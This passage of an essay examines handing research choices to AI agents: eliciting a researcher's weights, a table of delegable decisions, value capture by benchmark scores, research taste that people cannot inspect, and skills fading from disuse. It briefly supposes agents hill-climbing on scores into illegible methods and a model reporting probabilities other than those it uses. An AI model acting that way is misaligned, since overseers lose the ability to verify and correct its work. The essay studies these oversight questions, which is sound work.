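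A machine can also work out a person's weights from her choices. Suppose A has an 80% chance of success, and the researcher picks A when B's chance is 20% but picks B when it is 30%. She must then value B between about 2.7 and 4 times as much as A, and a few more questions would narrow the range. Models trained on one person's ratings can already predict many of their preferences, as in the TIGER study. But her choices show only what she values now, and she might change her mind after an hour with a pharmacist. If she has never thought about how much B matters, her answers may be little better than guesses, and the machine would turn them into a weight that looks far more precise than it is.

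Researchers already let other people choose problems for them. Many doctoral students work on a problem their supervisor picked. Even Polanyi, who emphasised independence, accepted that a scientist's choice depends partly on her materials and assistants, that grants should go to the subjects scientific opinion considers most promising, and that it is hard even to start an experiment other scientists consider unsound. If a student can leave the choice of topic to a supervisor, it isn't obvious why she could not leave it to a machine.

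One difference is that a student can ask her supervisor for reasons, and look for another supervisor if his aims are too far from hers. Khosrowi's answer is instead that automation spreads familiar flaws in human decisions much more widely. A supervisor with odd priorities affects a few students, while a model that most laboratories use could affect a whole field. Both answers are about the terms of delegation, and neither shows that delegation is wrong in itself.

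### Which decisions can researchers hand over?

At least six decisions in an automated project depend on what people want. In the arithmetic project, the researcher and the machine might share them like this:

| Decision | What the researcher has to weigh | How a machine could help |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Accurate sums against warnings about absurd prescriptions | Estimate each project's cost and chance of success |
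| The score | How many wrong sums are as bad as one missed warning | Find cases where the score and her own judgement disagree |
| The range of ideas | Whether a calculator counts as a solution | Suggest ideas that she ruled out for no good reason |
| Acceptable risks | How much worse the model may become at other things | Measure the damage |
| When to stop | Whether another week's improvement is worth the money | Forecast the improvement |
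| What counts as understanding | Whether she needs to know why a method works | Explain the method and test the explanation |

The agents in Anthropic's April study worked with little supervision, but people still chose the problem, the score and the vague starting directions. Wen and colleagues expect the score to become harder to define when agents work on full-sized commercial models, because a good method must also run efficiently on the company's hardware and fit its existing systems.

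In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where experts discussed automating AI research. They divide the work into four levels, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then proposing them, and setting directions and priorities at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. TasteVal has since tested AI on proposing experiments, but its designers chose the problems. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power companies devote to AI-designed experiments, as a sign of how far managers trust AI's taste.

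The decision to stop a search is among the easiest to delegate, because a mistake usually wastes only some computing time and the researcher can start the search again. She could value each extra percentage point of accuracy at $500 and have the machine stop when the predicted cost of the next point is higher than that. She would need to review the figure now and then, because the last point before the model becomes safe enough for a pharmacist to use may be worth far more than earlier ones.

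A machine can also draft the score and the limits on risk, as long as the researcher tests them on cases where she is confident of her judgement. It should show her when a small change in the weights would change the result. Reporting that A and B score equally at a weight of 4 would be more useful than just recommending A, because she would then know which judgement she was making.

Delegating the choice of problem requires more safeguards. The researcher should be able to find out why the machine chose a problem, compare its choice with the choices of people and differently trained models, and withdraw funding if the reasons are bad. If Kitcher is right, the people affected by the results should also have a say, such as patients, who bear most of the risk of a wrong dose.

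The last decision in the table, whether a researcher has understood a method, is the hardest to hand over to a machine. If she lets a machine decide, she has no independent check on the answer. AI assistance may not make up for a lack of expertise. Carlsmith suspects that it would be hard to help an average crowd worker evaluate new research in string theory, however good the tools.

Keeping decisions for people slows research down. If the researcher's decisions take up a tenth of a project's time, and machines do everything else instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, and Toner and colleagues describe such a bottleneck as one possible future for AI research. They also expect competition to push companies to automate as quickly as they can. People who keep the right to decide may therefore come under pressure to decide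 quickly or approve whatever the machine suggests.

### When the score becomes the aim

A researcher could keep every decision in the table for herself and still lose sight of her aims. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes people with subtle or still-forming values who enter a setting that offers a simpler version of those values, often a number. That version comes to dominate their decisions, or "takes over", as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

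In value capture, people stop acting on what they originally wanted. This is a separate problem from Goodhart's law, which is about the measure. The two are worse together than either is alone, because someone who cares only about the score has no reason to fix it when it fails.

Nguyen's main evidence comes from American law schools. Before the magazine US News and World Report began ranking them, schools pursued different missions, and students often chose one by visiting, reading about it or talking to people. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among prospective students and found that the rankings came to dominate most of their choices. Schools that kept a mission outside the ranking formula, such as supporting underserved local communities, fell in the rankings and lost donations and student interest, and most schools gave up their original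 missions. Incentives explain much of the schools' behaviour and some of the students', since employers read the rankings too, but most students seemed to care about the ranking itself.

A United Nations index of quality of life is a cleaner example, because no concrete reward depended on it. The committee that produced it warned emphatically that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments mostly ignored the warning and worked hard to raise their rank.

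Value capture can be hard to notice in oneself. Nguyen imagines an academic who would always say he cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each of his articles by its citations and then writes more like the successful ones. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because citations have replaced the academic's values only in how he applies them. Similarly, the arithmetic researcher could keep saying she wanted safe prescriptions while choosing every experiment by its benchmark score.

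A researcher can use a score without this happening. Nguyen gives the contrasting example of someone who counts steps to get fitter, asks after a few months whether her body feels better, and picks another goal if it doesn't. The researcher could set dates for asking pharmacists whether the model has become more useful, and record whether their answers ever led her to change the score. If they never did, either she chose an unusually good score or she stopped taking the answers seriously.

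There is less evidence from research itself. 99% Invisible's *The Score* describes how Nguyen became so bored with his own writing that he nearly left his profession after ten years, then ignored the metrics and followed his curiosity. This is only one case, and nobody seems to have studied whether the same thing happens to people who run automated searches. These people have an advantage over other academics because they can often redesign their score to suit a project, which nobody can do with citations. But they may see the score change many times a day and hear from a pharmacist only twice a year.

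### Taste that people cannot inspect

Machines may also come to choose research directions for reasons that people cannot follow. A commenter on the newsletter of Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's April study, argues that this would happen through experience. New doctoral students work mostly from explicit calculations and other people's recent papers, while established researchers rely more on a sense of what will be useful, which they find hard to explain. A model that did many papers' worth of research in a week could develop such a sense very quickly. People would then have to either follow judgement they could not inspect or overrule it and lose much of the speed.

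Nobody has yet measured this predicted effect. Human taste is also hard to inspect, as the physicists who dismissed Rayleigh's experiments showed. Polanyi thought science could rely on such judgement because scientists' fields overlap, so those in neighbouring fields can assess part of a scientist's work, and their own neighbours can assess part of theirs. If only copies of one model understood a field, there would be no such neighbours to assess the work done in it.

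A good record of successful choices would not fully solve the problem, because a researcher could not tell from the choices alone whether a model differed from her in its beliefs or its aims. Suppose it chooses B over A. It may give B's success a weight of three, as she does, but believe that B has a 30% chance of succeeding. Or it may agree with her that the chance is 20%, but give B's success a weight of five. She would want to follow a model that knew more about B's chances, but not one that had different aims.

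A researcher could ask the model for its probabilities, check over many projects whether things it considers 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and weigh the possible outcomes by her own values. She could then use the model's forecasting ability without adopting its aims, even if she couldn't explain how it forecasts. This depends on the model reporting the same probabilities that it uses.

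Errors may also be hard to inspect. Bowkis and colleagues warn of "alien mistakes", which do not resemble the ones people make. A reviewer with years of experience finding students' mistakes might not know where to look for these.

Wen and colleagues use a similar phrase, "alien science", for research that explores ideas people would not have considered. They welcome the wider range of ideas, but someone still has to verify the results. So far, they have been able to understand all the agents' methods, including the odd ones, in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They also measured the methods' complexity by counting lines of code and having Claude rate how complex the code was. Both measures rose with the score at first, then levelled off while the score kept rising.

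They still expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". As a remedy they propose, but have not tested, legibility training, which would presumably reward agents for work that people can follow. Agents do have room to improve. Graders in the Princeton-led study found the agents' papers very hard to understand, though because of poor writing rather than ideas beyond human reach.

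Legibility could become one more proxy, because an explanation can be clear, convincing and wrong. A stricter test would reward an explanation only if its readers could predict how the method would perform in a new setting. Developers would still have to decide how much performance to give up for a method they can understand. They might give up none when the method is a faster way to multiply matrices, since anyone can check the answer, but a great deal when it is meant to keep a powerful AI system honest.

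### What happens when people stop practising?

People need some taste of their own to notice when a machine's choices do not make sense. If agents choose most experiments, researchers will make fewer choices and learn less from how they turn out.

Sourbut's theory, in which taste builds up with experience and goes out of date, gives a rough idea of how this might happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year a researcher learns from four projects and loses a fifth of what she has learned. Her experience will settle at the equivalent of 20 projects. If she then delegates most of her work and learns from only one project a year, she will have the equivalent of 17 after one year, about 10 after five, and eventually five. Nobody knows how fast research taste really fades, but a loss like this would be easy to miss in the first year and serious by the fifth.

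There is little direct evidence on whether researchers' judgement weakens when they delegate to machines. Khosrowi notes that critics of automated decisions in other fields have raised concerns about the loss of important skills. Toner and colleagues think that people would probably oversee AI research less closely as machines did more of it. In the most extreme future they describe, human understanding of the research falls towards zero. These are forecasts. A proper test would measure researchers' judgement before and after they began to delegate, and compare it with that of colleagues who did not.

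Newcomers may have the most to lose, because they have not yet developed research taste. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company laying off junior research engineers and hiring research scientists instead could be a sign that it expects to automate the engineers' work soon. If scientists first learn to choose experiments in those junior jobs, the layoffs would save money but leave the company with fewer people able to supervise its agents later.

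Automation could also give people more practice at judging research ideas than they have ever had. Published papers usually leave out promising ideas that failed, but Wen and colleagues point out that their agents recorded every failure, and that researchers can now send agents to investigate their own questions. A student could read 100 proposals from the agents' records, predict which ones had worked, and check her answers the same afternoon, which would be much faster feedback on her taste than most researchers get. This exercise would train her to predict the score, so she would also need practice at judging whether a method that scored well had helped the pharmacist.
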